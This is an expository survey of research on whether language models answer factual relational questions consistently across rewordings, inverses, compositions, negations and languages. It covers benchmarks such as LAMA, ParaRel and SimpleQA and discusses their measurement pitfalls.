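# Logical and Paraphrase Consistency of Relational Knowledge in Language Models

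## What consistent factual knowledge means

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. In the process it learns many facts, including facts about how things are related, such as who married whom, which company makes a product, and which city lies in which country. Research on the consistency of relational knowledge examines whether a model gives the same answer when a question is reworded, whether it also affirms what its answers imply, and whether all its answers can be true at once.

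### Facts as triples

The usual notation for such a fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, for example (Paris, capital of, France). An invented family will do for most of the cases that matter. Marta and Jonas are a married couple with one daughter, Ida, who was born in Bergen, a city in Norway:

- (Marta, spouse of, Jonas)
- (Marta, parent of, Ida)
- (Jonas, parent of, Ida)
- (Ida, born in, Bergen)
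- (Bergen, located in, Norway)

The list becomes a knowledge graph if we draw every person and place as a node and every relation as a labelled arrow from subject to object. Google popularized the name with its Knowledge Graph in 2012, and the survey *Knowledge Graphs* (2020) found several competing definitions in use since. The simplest treats the graph as the set of triples. A more demanding one also requires a reasoner, a program that derives new facts from the stored ones.

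That difference matters because the five triples imply others that are not in the list. "Spouse of" is symmetric, meaning it is its own inverse, so (Jonas, spouse of, Marta) follows. "Child of" is the inverse of "parent of", so (Ida, child of, Marta) follows too. Composition, the chaining of relations, gives (Ida, born in, Norway) from the last two entries. A database with a suitable reasoner returns all of these, but one has to test whether a language model does.

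### Getting a fact out of a language model

Researchers have to get facts out of a language model through text, because it has no table of triples to look up. A common method is cloze prompting, described in the review *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021). A template turns a triple into a sentence, the researcher blanks out the object, and the model fills the gap. With a chat model, researchers can ask directly, "Where was Ida born?" Elicitation means how an answer is obtained, including the wording, the answer format, the language and the surrounding text.

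Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, used cloze prompts to test whether a language model could serve as a knowledge base. Filling a knowledge base from text requires a chain of extraction tools, in which errors accumulate, and a list of relations chosen in advance. A language model needs no such list or human annotation, and users can query it about any relation.

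Their test, LAMA, draws on several collections of facts. For the largest, the team took 41 relations from the public database Wikidata, with up to 1,000 facts each, and wrote one template per relation, such as "X was born in Y". Each model then ranked about 21,000 candidate words for the missing object, Y. The team says a model knows a fact if it predicts this object. This definition is narrow and practical, and it leaves open whether a model believes anything.

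BERT-large, the best of the models tested, ranked the right word first for 32.3% of the Wikidata facts on average. A conventional extraction system, given generous help in matching names, reached 33.8%. BERT-large's score varied with the type of relation, from 74.5% where subjects and objects pair one to one, as capitals and countries do, to 34.2% where many subjects share an object and 24.3% where a subject can have several objects. BERT-large is a small model from 2018, so these figures are a starting point for the research and a poor guide to how much current models know.

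In one published example, BERT-large gave Rome and Florence the same rounded score for the blank in "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in", a probability of roughly one in six each. Florence is correct, but with scores this close, a slight change in wording could plausibly change which city ranks first. Petroni and colleagues knew that templates matter and argued that a single template therefore gives a lower bound on what a model knows, since another might succeed where theirs failed. That is reasonable for counting retrievable facts, but it doesn't settle what to record when one template produces Florence and another produces Rome. The team made a first check with ten Wikipedia sentences per fact and left measuring this variation systematically to later work.

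If a model's answers formed one readable graph, that graph would be more useful than a count of retrievable facts. An auditor could search it for errors without having to guess the right question, and an engineer who corrected one triple could see which others must change with it. The most ambitious use is microscope AI, which Evan Hubinger describes in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train a model to predict some body of data, use interpretability tools to find out what it learned, and let people act on that knowledge instead of deploying the model to act. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, which summarizes the thinking of an interpretability researcher then at OpenAI, describes it as "a way of learning about the world without directly taking actions in it". It gives the example of having access to all the linguistic knowledge inside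 Google Translate instead of just using it. Olah doubted that microscopes could compete with AI agents, though *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists some early successes, including chess concepts that researchers extracted from the program AlphaZero and taught to grandmasters. A graph built from a model's answers would be a weaker tool than the one Olah had in mind, which examines the network's internals instead of its output.

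### Three ways for answers to fail

A model has paraphrase consistency if it gives the same answer when a question is reworded. A model that answers "Bergen" to "Where was Ida born?" but "Oslo" to "What is Ida's birthplace?" is unstable.

Suppose the model names Ida as Marta's daughter but, when asked who Ida's mother is, replies that it doesn't know. The model has omitted a fact that its other answer implies, but it hasn't told the user anything false.

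A contradiction is worse than an omission. If the model confirms that Marta is married to Jonas but denies that Jonas is married to Marta, the two answers cannot both be true. Some contradictions involve more than two answers. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a well-known case from Macaw, a question-answering model that answered yes to "Is a magpie a bird?" and "Does a bird have wings?" but no to "Does a magpie have wings?" Any two of these answers are compatible, so comparing answers in pairs would miss the contradiction. Logical consistency means having neither contradictions nor omissions.

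These failures can overlap. The answers Bergen and Oslo are both unstable and contradictory, because Ida has only one birthplace. If Marta had a second daughter, Nora, a model might name Ida under one wording and Nora under another, which would be instability without contradiction. The difference between omission and contradiction matters when the answers are written down as a graph, because a reasoner can fill in a missing triple, but someone has to decide which contradictory triple to remove.

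Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) surveyed the field in *Consistency in Language Models* and found no agreed definition of consistency, with some definitions conflicting. Many papers use the term "semantic consistency" for paraphrase consistency. To measure consistency, some studies vary the question, while others ask the same question many times and compare the replies. Novikova and colleagues warn that the repeated-question method can exaggerate inconsistency at high temperature settings, which make a model pick unlikely words more often.

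### When two different answers conflict

Two different answers are inconsistent only if the relation allows just one correct answer. "Born in" is single-valued, meaning that each subject has one correct object, whereas "shares a border with" can have several. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, give the example of Greece, which borders both Albania and Bulgaria. They built a set of reworded prompts for 38 relations and measured consistency only on the 31 that they classed as single-valued.

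Consistency also depends on the direction of a relation, because the inverse of a single-valued relation often has many correct answers. Ida has one birthplace, but many people were born in Bergen. If a model is asked to name someone born in Bergen, an answer other than Ida doesn't contradict the fact that she was born there.

Even "born in" is single-valued only at a fixed level of detail. As Elazar and colleagues note, two cities conflict as birthplaces, but a city and its country do not. "Born in" composes with "located in", so anyone born in Bergen, which is in Norway, was also born in Norway. Bergen and Sweden do conflict, although one is a city and the other a country. To tell these cases apart, a checker needs the triple (Bergen, located in, Norway) or its equivalent. Elazar and colleagues define consistency as the absence of contradictory predictions, but their measure cannot make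 this distinction because it counts two predictions as consistent only when the model picks the same object twice. They also limit the model's choices to objects that occur with the relation in the database, which excludes stray words and makes the task easier.

Facts that change over time cause a similar problem. Where the law permits only one spouse, "spouse of" has at most one correct answer on any given day but can have several over a lifetime, so two names for Jonas's wife may both be correct if he remarried. Two answers about a birthplace may also be different spellings of the same city. Some apparent contradictions therefore come from faults in the question or the scoring.

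### Consistency without accuracy

A model can be perfectly consistent and still wrong, for example if it gives Oslo as Ida's birthplace under every wording when she was born elsewhere. Elazar and colleagues therefore treat correctness as a separate goal. One of their baselines always returns the most common object for each relation, regardless of the subject, and it scores 100% on consistency but 23.1% on accuracy.

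The same baseline shows that answers can be consistent across paraphrases without being logically consistent. For "spouse of", it has everyone married to the same person, including that person. These answers stay the same however the question is worded, but they cannot all be true, at least where nobody may have two spouses. Giving everyone the same birthplace is odd but logically possible.

True answers cannot contradict each other, so when two answers conflict, at least one is wrong, even if we don't know which. The rate of conflict therefore gives a lower bound on the error rate. If two wordings of a birthplace question get conflicting answers for 30% of the people in a test, at most one of the two answers is right for each of those people, so the average error rate over the two wordings is at least 15%. This makes consistency tests useful where no trusted list of answers exists. They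 cannot show that a model is accurate, because a model that repeats the same wrong answers across wordings will have a low rate of conflict, however many of its answers are wrong.

### A general formula

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, put all these requirements into one form. Take two questions x₁ and x₂ and the model's answers y₁ and y₂. Let R be a relation that may or may not hold between the questions, and S a relation that may or may not hold between the answers. The score is

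φ = 1[R(x₁, x₂) → S(y₁, y₂)] − 1

The bracket counts as 1 if the statement inside it is true and as 0 otherwise. If the questions are related by R and the answers fail S, φ is −1. In every other case it is 0, so unrelated questions cost nothing. The formula extends to any number of questions, and different choices of R and S give the different kinds of consistency:

| How the questions are related (R) | What must hold between the answers (S) | In the family |
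|---|---|---|
| They mean the same | Same answer | Both wordings of the birthplace question get "Bergen" |
| One asks for the inverse relation | Matching answer | Marta's daughter is Ida, and Ida's mother is Marta |
| One follows from the others by composition | If yes to the others, then yes to this one | Born in Bergen, Bergen in Norway, so born in Norway |
| They propose rival objects for a single-valued relation | Not yes to both | Born in Bergen, born in Oslo |

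Paraphrase consistency is an invariance, meaning that the answer should stay the same when the question is reworded. An inverse relation usually calls for an equivariance, in which the answer has to change in step with the question. For example, "Who is Marta's daughter?" and "Who is Ida's mother?" should get different names, each of which appears in the other question. To check this, S has to take the questions as input as well as the answers, which the more general version of φ allows. Yes-or-no questions avoid this complication, since "Is Marta Ida's mother?" and "Is Ida Marta's daughter?" should get the same answer.

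S must be chosen carefully. Pres and colleagues propose that, for factual consistency, contradictory statements should get contradictory verdicts. This is right for a statement and its negation but too strict for rival birthplaces. Ida might have been born in a third city, making both statements false, so the last row of the table rules out only answering yes to both.

Chance also affects the score, because the objective averages φ over answers that the model samples. Suppose a model replies "Bergen" 80% of the time and "Oslo" 20% of the time, however the question is worded. Two independent replies agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so the average score is −0.32 even though the wording has no effect. Elazar and colleagues avoid this by comparing only the top-ranked answer to each prompt.

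Ordinary training contains nothing like φ. Elazar and colleagues write that "nothing in the training process explicitly targets" consistency. Supervised training maximizes a sum of terms log p(y | x), one for each example, where p(y | x) is the probability the model gives to the desired text y after the input x. Reinforcement learning replaces the log-probability with a reward, again for one input and one output at a time. If the training text includes "Ida was born in Bergen", training raises the probability of "Bergen" after those words. What the model then produces after "Ida's birthplace is", or when asked who was born in Bergen, depends on how far the change carries over through the weights that all these inputs share. If it doesn't carry over, the objective does not penalize the failure unless the other sentence also occurs in the data.

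Pres and colleagues accept that a sufficiently flexible model could become consistent as a by-product of training if the data were regular enough and covered enough cases. They doubt that the data will cover enough cases, since developers have nearly used up the text they can easily obtain and the inconsistencies remain. The text also gives conflicting birthplaces for many people, and a model that fitted it perfectly would reproduce those conflicts. They propose adding φ to the training objective alongside the usual terms. A model could easily satisfy φ alone, for instance by never making a claim that another of its answers could contradict.

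## Tests that reword the same factual question

LAMA had one template per relation, so it could not test how rewording affects a model's answers. Elazar and colleagues addressed this in 2021 with ParaRel, which has 328 templates for 38 relations, with 2 to 20 for each. They started from LAMA's templates, added correct paraphrases from an automatically collected set, took others from Wikipedia sentences that mention a known subject and object together, and wrote the rest by hand. In one example, the model has to complete both "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on", choosing each time from the objects that the database lists for that relation.

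### Pairwise agreement

ParaRel's score is pairwise agreement, the share of all pairs of wordings that get the same answer. Eight wordings of a question make 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs. If six wordings get "Bergen" and two get "Oslo", the six make 15 matching pairs and the two make one, so 16 of the 28 pairs agree. The score is then 57%, even though the model gave the same answer to three-quarters of the wordings. If only one of the eight wordings gets a different answer, the score is 75%, and an even split between two answers gives 43%. Elazar and colleagues average the score over the facts in each relation and then over the relations, so a relation with 2 templates counts as much as one with 20.

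BERT-large, a 2018 model, scored 61.1% for agreement between wordings. With LAMA's original templates, it gave the right object for 48.1% of the facts. It was right under every wording for 29.5% of them and under at least one wording for 65.7%. The share of facts BERT-large knows is therefore between about 30% and 66%, depending on how many wordings it must answer correctly. Agreement means little without accuracy figures, because the baseline that always returns the most common object agrees with itself perfectly even when it is wrong.

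Agreement also varied a lot between relations, from 92% for capitals to 44% for owners. For the Dutch statesman Adriaan Pauw, BERT-large correctly chose Amsterdam after "was born in", but chose Madagascar after "is native to" and Luxembourg in "is a ___-born person". The last two wordings more naturally take a country, so they arguably ask a slightly different question. For Yahoo! Messenger, three wordings produced the same wrong developer, Microsoft.

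Elazar and colleagues also took the vectors of numbers that the models' last layer computes at the blank and grouped them by similarity. The vectors mostly grouped by template, whereas they would have grouped by country if they mainly encoded the fact in question. In all but one model, though, the strength of the grouping by template had almost no correlation with how consistent the answers were. Much of what the vectors encode apparently has no effect on the answer, so their overall similarity is a poor guide to consistency.

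The team then tried to train the inconsistency away. Let Qₙ and Qₘ be the probabilities that the model gives to the candidate answers under wordings n and m. Their consistency loss adds up the differences over all pairs of wordings:

L_c = Σ [D(Qₙ‖Qₘ) + D(Qₘ‖Qₙ)], for all n < m

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Gradient training needs a quantity that changes smoothly with the weights, so it can't directly reward matching top answers, which change in jumps. Elazar and colleagues added L_c to the usual fill-in-the-blank loss and continued training BERT-base on three relations. On 25 other relations, agreement rose from 58.2% to 64.0% and accuracy from 45.6% to 47.4%. The same training without L_c reached 60.9% agreement, so about half of the gain in agreement came from the extra training text. When they kept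 L_c but dropped the fill-in-the-blank loss, agreement rose to 80.8% but accuracy fell to 16.9%. The model had become consistent in an easy way, much like the baseline. Later training on paraphrases worked better, and in *RoParQ* (2025) small fine-tuned models roughly matched much larger untuned models in consistency.

### Larger models and retrieval

In *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023) cleaned up ParaRel and then tested whether larger LLaMA models solve the problem. The original data listed both Sony and Nintendo as the producer of the SNES-CD, for example, and 280 of the 900 entries for official languages were duplicates, so that relation was not single-valued. Other faults were harder to remove. The answer list for birthplaces contains Glasgow and Scotland, both of which can be right, and some templates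 produce clumsy sentences such as "Anne Redpath died at Edinburgh". Clumsy wording affected the consistency of every model.

On the cleaned data, agreement rose from 67% for the LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters to 71% for the one with 65 billion, or roughly one point for each doubling in size. Atlas, which retrieves 20 Wikipedia passages before it answers, reached 74% with only 330 million parameters and 77% with 880 million. Without the passages, the smaller Atlas fell to 60%, the same as BERT-large. This drop somewhat overstates the benefit of retrieval, because Atlas was not trained to work without passages, but the model it was developed from scored about the same, at 59%.

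Retrieval helped less when a fact counted only if the model was right under every wording. By that measure, the small Atlas got 42% of the facts right and the largest LLaMA got 43%. Retrieval is also of limited use for studying what the model itself has learned, because some of the added consistency comes from Wikipedia and not from the model's weights.

### Right under one wording, wrong under another

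Filling blanks from a fixed list suits models like BERT, but people ask chat models full questions and get free-form replies. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models this way, dating from 2023 to 2025 and ranging from GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 to Qwen 3 and GPT-4.1. Two of the four question sets are factual. SimpleQA has hard questions with one short answer, and TruthfulQA has questions that invite a common misconception. The other two, GSM8K and MATH-500, contain mathematics problems.

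For each question, GPT-4.1-mini wrote several paraphrases, following a hint such as "reorder the clauses" or "use a casual tone". The team discarded those that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether the meaning was the same, and a separate model checked that the original question and the paraphrase implied each other. For the two factual sets, four judge models labelled each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and a label counted only if at least three agreed. For the mathematics problems, the team checked the numerical answers, treating equivalent forms such as 0.25 and 1/4 as the same.

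The tested models used deterministic decoding, which always takes the most probable next word. This removes most random variation in answers, though commercial models can still vary slightly. Without it, the variation can be large. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, repeated identical multiple-choice questions and found that small models typically answered only 50% to 85% of them consistently.

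GPT-4.1, released in 2025, answered 38.3% of the SimpleQA questions correctly in their original wording and 37.4% on average across paraphrases. These averages are close, but for about a quarter of the questions, whether GPT-4.1 answered correctly depended on the wording. It was right under at least one wording for 49.2% of the questions and under all of them for only 25.0%. The most common label across the paraphrases differed from the label for the original question in 13.9% of cases, and 29.7% of the paraphrase sets contained more than one label.

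The averages hide this because gains and losses cancel out. Of the questions GPT-4.1 first got right, 11.3% were no longer right by majority across the paraphrases, which lowered overall accuracy by 4.3 percentage points. Of the questions it did not get right at first, 7.2% became right, which raised accuracy by 4.4 points. Faghih and colleagues take the gains as evidence that memorization of test questions cannot be the whole explanation. A model that had only memorized the published wording should lose accuracy when the wording changes and rarely gain any.

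They also treat a correct answer under any wording as a sign that the model has the knowledge but retrieves it unreliably. They argue that a correct answer is very unlikely by chance when there are thousands of possible answers. But a model's guesses are rarely spread evenly over all of them. Suppose its answers are split equally among five candidates, one of which is correct, and each of eight wordings draws a fresh answer. At least one answer will then be correct 83% of the time (1 − 0.8⁸), even though the model does not favor the correct candidate. The 49.2% is therefore better read as an upper limit on GPT-4.1's knowledge of these facts, and the 25.0% is a safer guide to how many of the facts could be written into a knowledge graph.

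### What counts as a different answer

The three labels do not record which answer the model gave, and this distorts the results in two ways. If a model answers "Oslo" under one wording and declines to answer under another, the test counts a disagreement because the labels differ, even though declining to answer does not contradict "Oslo". If it answers "Oslo" and then "Stavanger" when the correct answer is Bergen, the test counts these contradictory answers as agreeing because both are incorrect.

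For GPT-4.1, gains and losses of correct answers make up 8.7 of the 13.9 points of mismatch on SimpleQA. The other 5 or so points are switches between "incorrect" and "not attempted", which make up almost all of the mismatch for small models. Qwen 3 with 1.7 billion parameters had mixed labels in 47.2% of its paraphrase sets, but it answered at least one wording correctly for only 2.4% of the questions, so rewording mostly changed whether it attempted an answer.

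GPT-4.1-mini shows the opposite distortion. It looks more stable than GPT-4.1 because its mismatch on SimpleQA was only 6.9%, half that of the larger model. But 80% of its answers were wrong, and the right-or-wrong labels don't record whether it gave the same wrong answer each time. Faghih and colleagues' mathematics results suggest how much disagreement such labels could hide, because there they also compared the numerical answers. On GSM8K, the chance that Llama 3 8B's answers to two randomly chosen wordings disagreed was 0.17 when only right and wrong counted, and 0.29 when different wrong numbers counted as different. For GPT-4.1 the figure rose only from 0.08 to 0.10, but it gets few of these problems wrong. It gets half of the SimpleQA questions wrong, which leaves much more room for hidden contradictions.

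Anyone building a knowledge graph would want to distinguish refusals from conflicting answers. ParaRel handles conflicting answers better because it compares the objects themselves, but its format does not allow a model to decline to answer.

### Model size, written reasoning and self-paraphrasing

Faghih and colleagues used six sizes of Qwen 3, a 2025 model family that can answer directly or write out its reasoning first. They averaged the results over all four question sets and concluded that both size and written reasoning improve consistency. The results for the two factual sets alone show this less clearly. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the majority label across paraphrases differed from the original label.

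| Parameters | SimpleQA, direct | SimpleQA, with reasoning | TruthfulQA, direct | TruthfulQA, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 9.1 | 28.4 | 21.9 | 20.0 |
| 1.7 billion | 21.8 | 13.7 | 23.1 | 17.7 |
| 4 billion | 20.3 | 18.8 | 19.0 | 10.9 |
| 8 billion | 16.3 | 20.2 | 15.7 | 8.0 |
| 14 billion | 16.3 | 19.2 | 11.7 | 9.9 |
| 32 billion | 15.0 | 20.5 | 13.7 | 9.5 |

On TruthfulQA, written reasoning reduced the mismatch for models of every size. On SimpleQA, it increased the mismatch for four of the six models, including the three largest. A likely reason is that reasoning can help a model reject a common misconception but can't supply an obscure date that the model never learned. The comparison is imperfect because fewer replies received an agreed label in reasoning mode (840 against 1,024 for the largest model). The smallest model declined to answer 90% of the questions,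 so its low mismatch of 9.1% isn't a sign of reliability.

Because models answer more questions correctly under at least one wording than under the original wording, Faghih and colleagues proposed self-paraphrasing, in which the model first writes several paraphrases of the question and then answers with all of them in its context. On part of SimpleQA, this increased the share of correct answers for six of seven models. For GPT-4.1, the share rose from 39.4% to 41.8%.

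For several models, wrong answers also rose sharply. GPT-3.5 went from 9.2% to 12.3% correct, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it declined far less often. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 19% to 15%. GPT-4o was the only model to give fewer correct answers with self-paraphrasing, but its accuracy on attempted questions rose from 45% to 49%. In many cases, then, self-paraphrasing seems to have changed how often models attempted an answer more than what they could retrieve. The experiment measured only accuracy, so it did not test whether self-paraphrasing makes the final answers depend less on how the user words the question.

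### Results for newer models

GPT-5, from August 2025, is the strongest model in any of these studies. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested it with paraphrases designed to cause wrong answers. They trained a small model to rewrite questions and rewarded it when a rewrite made another model answer incorrectly. A judge model, DeepSeek-V3, checked that the rewrites kept the original meaning, and those that failed this check received no reward.

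The results cover only questions that GPT-5 had first answered correctly. On the SimpleQuestions dataset, a single rewrite led to a wrong answer for about 10% of these questions, and at least one of five rewrites did so for 25% to 26%. The share with at least one wrong answer across five rewrites was 13% to 18% on PopQA, which asks about entities of varying popularity, and 12% to 15% on TruthfulQA. Weaker models did far worse. Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, which the rewriter had trained against, failed on at least one of five rewrites for up to 87% of the questions in each set.

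These rates were measured under deliberate pressure, so ordinary users should see fewer failures. Yu and colleagues also count only the correct answers that become wrong when a question is reworded. They leave out wrong answers that become correct, which the GPT-4.1 results show also happens.

There is little evidence for models from 2026. *Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026) studied how models react when a user insists on a false answer, using only questions that each model had first answered correctly in two different wordings. Out of 1,500 questions, Qwen 3.5 answered both wordings correctly for 6.5% with 2 billion parameters, 16.1% with 4 billion and 19.1% with 9 billion. These are small models running in compressed form on local machines. The figures also do not separate questions that a model answered correctly in only one wording from those it answered incorrectly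 in both, so they cannot be used to calculate how often rewording changed whether an answer was correct. It is still unknown how often the frontier models of 2026 change their answers when a question is reworded.

### Yes-or-no questions and tests of what a model knows

An easy way to check a triple is to ask the model a yes-or-no question about it. In *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026) reworded such questions by substituting synonyms or antonyms and by adding weaker or stronger phrases that seek agreement. Many of the open and commercial models tested said "yes" more often when the question sought agreement. A model might thus accept a false triple when asked "Ida was born in Oslo, wasn't she?" but reject it when asked "Was Ida born in Oslo?" Antonyms caused particular trouble. Replacing "older" with "younger"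 normally reverses the right answer, so the model has to change its reply as well as recognize the question. Some of these tendencies were present before developers trained the models to act as assistants, and that training did not fully remove them.

Unstable answers would do less harm if one could tell when a model is guessing and leave those triples out of the graph. In *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025) tested the consistency of six methods for detecting such guesses, using multiple-choice questions and models from 2023 and 2024. One method uses the probability the model assigns to its answer, another relies on the model's stated confidence, and a third adds "none of the above" to the answer options.

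Trivial changes to the prompt altered which questions a method flagged as unknown. The overlap is the share of questions flagged both before and after a change, out of all those flagged at either point. With the probability method and Mistral 7B, shuffling the answer options left an overlap of just 28%, although the verdict stayed the same for 75% of all questions. Adding a worked example to the prompt could reduce consistency further. One method asks the model whether it needs more information, and when the reply in the example was "No", the model tended to copy it. Some methods were less consistent on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters than on one with 1 or 3 billion.

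Different methods also disagreed with each other. On Mistral 7B, asking for a confidence score led to the same verdict as adding "none of the above" for 54% of the questions in one set and only 7% in another, whereas coin tosses would agree 50% of the time. Much of the disagreement arises because some methods call an answer unknown more readily than others. Someone building a knowledge graph would therefore get very different graphs depending on which of these methods they used to filter triples.

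### Other languages

Translation is another way to reword a question. In *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models*, Fierro and Søgaard (2022) translated ParaRel's templates into 45 languages with five translation systems. They kept translations on which at least two systems agreed, along with those from Microsoft's translator, which native speakers had found reliable in several languages. They then measured how well a model's answers to different wordings agreed within each language. Multilingual BERT scored 53% in English, the same as the English-only BERT, but only 43% on average across languages. XLM-R, a larger multilingual model from 2020, also averaged 43%.

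Adding a full stop at the end of the sentence raised multilingual BERT's agreement in Japanese from 52% to 55% and lowered it in simplified Chinese from 51% to 46%. The Japanese score was high partly because the model kept choosing the same common word. When Fierro and Søgaard counted only pairs that were both consistent and correct, the Japanese score fell to 10%, among the lowest of all the languages.

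In *Exploring Coherence of LLMs in Multilingual Question Answering*, Campese and Lauriola took 1,000 questions from SimpleQA and a version of PopQA and generated variants in English, Italian, German, Chinese, Japanese and Vietnamese. They tested 11 open models from 2024 and 2025, with 3.8 to 235 billion parameters. They converted each answer into a vector and scored each model by how similar the vectors' directions were on average. Eight of the 11 models scored lower across all languages together than within any single language. Qwen 3 with 80 billion parameters, for instance, scored 54.5 to 59.9 within individual languages and 49.1 across all of them.

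This suggests that answers vary more when the language changes than when a question is reworded within one language, but the measure is imprecise. Two answers that name different years can have very similar vectors, and the same answer in Japanese and German may not have identical ones. The 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 had a lower overall similarity than the 80-billion-parameter version (46.1 against 49.1) although it was more accurate (41.3% against 35.1%), so a higher similarity score does not always indicate greater knowledge. Comparing the named objects directly, as in ParaRel, would be more conclusive.

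### Whether the paraphrases mean the same

All of these tests assume that the reworded questions are equivalent, but few paraphrases are strictly equivalent. Elazar and colleagues accept this and use the term "quasi-paraphrase" for wordings that are close enough in practice. Yang, He and colleagues (2024), in *UniArk*, describe a clear case from ParaTrex, their larger successor to ParaRel, which has 1,526 templates, most of them generated by GPT-3.5. In LAMA's template "X plays Y", Y could be something other than a musical instrument, but many of the new templates specify an instrument, which makes them narrower than the original.

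Most of the teams asked people to check their material:

| Source | What people checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elazar and colleagues | 156 ParaRel paraphrases and 61 deliberately false ones | Agreement of 95.5% on the paraphrases and 98.3% on the false ones |
| Yang and colleagues | 82 ParaTrex paraphrases and 42 deliberately false ones | Judges accepted 92% of the paraphrases and caught 96.9% of the false ones |
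| Faghih and colleagues | About 1,250 pairs of questions | Agreement of 96.9% on SimpleQA, 98.0% on TruthfulQA and 92.4% on GSM8K |
| Campese and Lauriola | 300 English and Italian variants | About 95% equivalent |
| Fierro and Søgaard | Half of the templates in 11 languages | 16% wrong and 20% in need of changes |
| Dutta and colleagues | 690 test items, on 12 criteria | 457 kept |

The last two rows show the errors that machines can introduce when they write or translate the material, although Dutta and colleagues checked for more than equivalence. Correcting the faulty translations changed Fierro and Søgaard's results by only one or two points in a couple of languages. In the English sets, people accept at least nine in ten paraphrases, so bad paraphrases cannot explain why 39% of BERT-large's pairs disagreed.

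Faulty paraphrases matter much more when a test counts the worst result out of several. If 5% of paraphrases change the question, about 23% of sets of five contain at least one that does (1 − 0.95⁵). The effect on the score will be smaller, because a changed question can still get the same answer. Still, 23% is close to the 25% to 26% of SimpleQuestions items on which GPT-5 failed at least one of five rewrites. Yu and colleagues' training may make this worse, because it also rewards a rewrite that changes the meaning if the judge model does not detect the change. They argue from further analyses that shifts in meaning do not explain the failures, but a human check of the rewrites that caused errors would be more convincing. Faulty paraphrases would also lower GPT-4.1's score of 25.0% for "right under all wordings", for the same reason.

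Faghih and colleagues tested the objection on GSM8K by requiring GPT-5 to also approve each paraphrase, which raised agreement with the human judges from 92.4% to about 97.7%. The mismatch barely changed for weaker models, with GPT-3.5 staying near 12.7%, but it fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. Stricter screening therefore removed a third to a half of the stronger models' apparent inconsistency on these problems. The correction is probably smaller for SimpleQA, whose original paraphrases were better, but as models improve, a growing share of the remaining disagreement may come from faulty paraphrases.

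## Tests of negation and of implications between relations

Paraphrase tests use questions that mean the same thing, while other tests use questions about different facts that a rule connects. For example, if Marta is Ida's mother, Ida cannot be Marta's mother. If Ida is older than her sister Nora, and Nora is older than their brother Per, then Ida is older than Per. None of these tests involves retraining the model, so they measure how consistent its existing answers are.

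### The violation rate

Each rule has a premise and a conclusion. The violation rate is the share of rules whose conclusion the model rejects, out of those whose premise it accepts:

violation rate = (premise accepted and conclusion rejected) / (premise accepted)

Suppose a tester asks a model about 10 rules of the form "if X is Y's parent, then Y is X's child". The model accepts 8 of the premises and rejects 2 of the 8 conclusions that follow, so its violation rate is 2/8, or 25%. The other two rules don't count because the model didn't accept their premises.

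Dividing the 2 violations by all 10 rules would give 20%, but this figure can fall because a model rejects more premises. A model that answers "no" to everything would violate none of the 10 rules and score 0%. Dividing by the number of accepted premises instead gives 0/0, which is undefined, as it should be, because the test provides no evidence of how the model handles the rules. The φ score of Pres and colleagues has the same weakness when averaged over all rules, since it counts a rule as satisfied whenever the model rejects the premise. A violation rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of accepted premises.

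Answers of "I don't know" should be counted separately from contradictions. If the model in the example rejects two conclusions and answers "I don't know" to a third, it has two contradictions (25%) and one omission (12.5%).

A model that answers "yes" to everything also has a violation rate of zero on these rules. Detecting such a model requires questions whose correct answer is "no", which rules about negation and antisymmetry can supply.

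### Negation

A statement and its negation have opposite truth values, so a consistent model accepts exactly one of them. Cheng and colleagues give the example of Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model, which answered "true" to both "Is an albatross an organism?" and "Is an albatross not an organism?" *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) describes a version for probabilities, in which the probabilities of a true fact and its negation should sum to one. A model that gives 0.9 to "Ida was born in Bergen" should give 0.1 to "Ida was not born in Bergen". Passing this test proves little on its own, because a model that gives 0.5 to every statement also passes.

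Kassner and Schütze (2019) ran an early large test in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*. They added words such as "not" to LAMA's fill-in-the-blank sentences and compared the top-ranked word before and after. BERT-large completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly", and it gave "dog" as both what a beagle is and what a beagle is not. On the Wikidata facts, its top word stayed the same after negation for 23% of facts in one-to-one relations, 45% in relations where many subjects share an object, and 54% in relations where a subject can have several objects.

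Models sometimes changed their answers without understanding the negation. BERT-large repeated its answer after negation for only 0.3% of birth dates, but its completions of the negated sentences were often nonsense. Kassner and Schütze suspected that negated sentences are too rare in training text. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (Rezaei and Blanco, 2025) cites an estimate that about a quarter of English sentences contain negation, so probably only certain kinds of negated sentences are rare, such as "A beagle is not a type of horse."

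Kassner and Schütze also trained a BERT model from scratch on invented sentences, half of them negated. It memorized both kinds but got only about 20% right on sentences it had not seen. After further training to label sentences as true or false, it scored 100%. BERT could therefore learn negation from labeled sentences, but did not learn it from predicting missing words.

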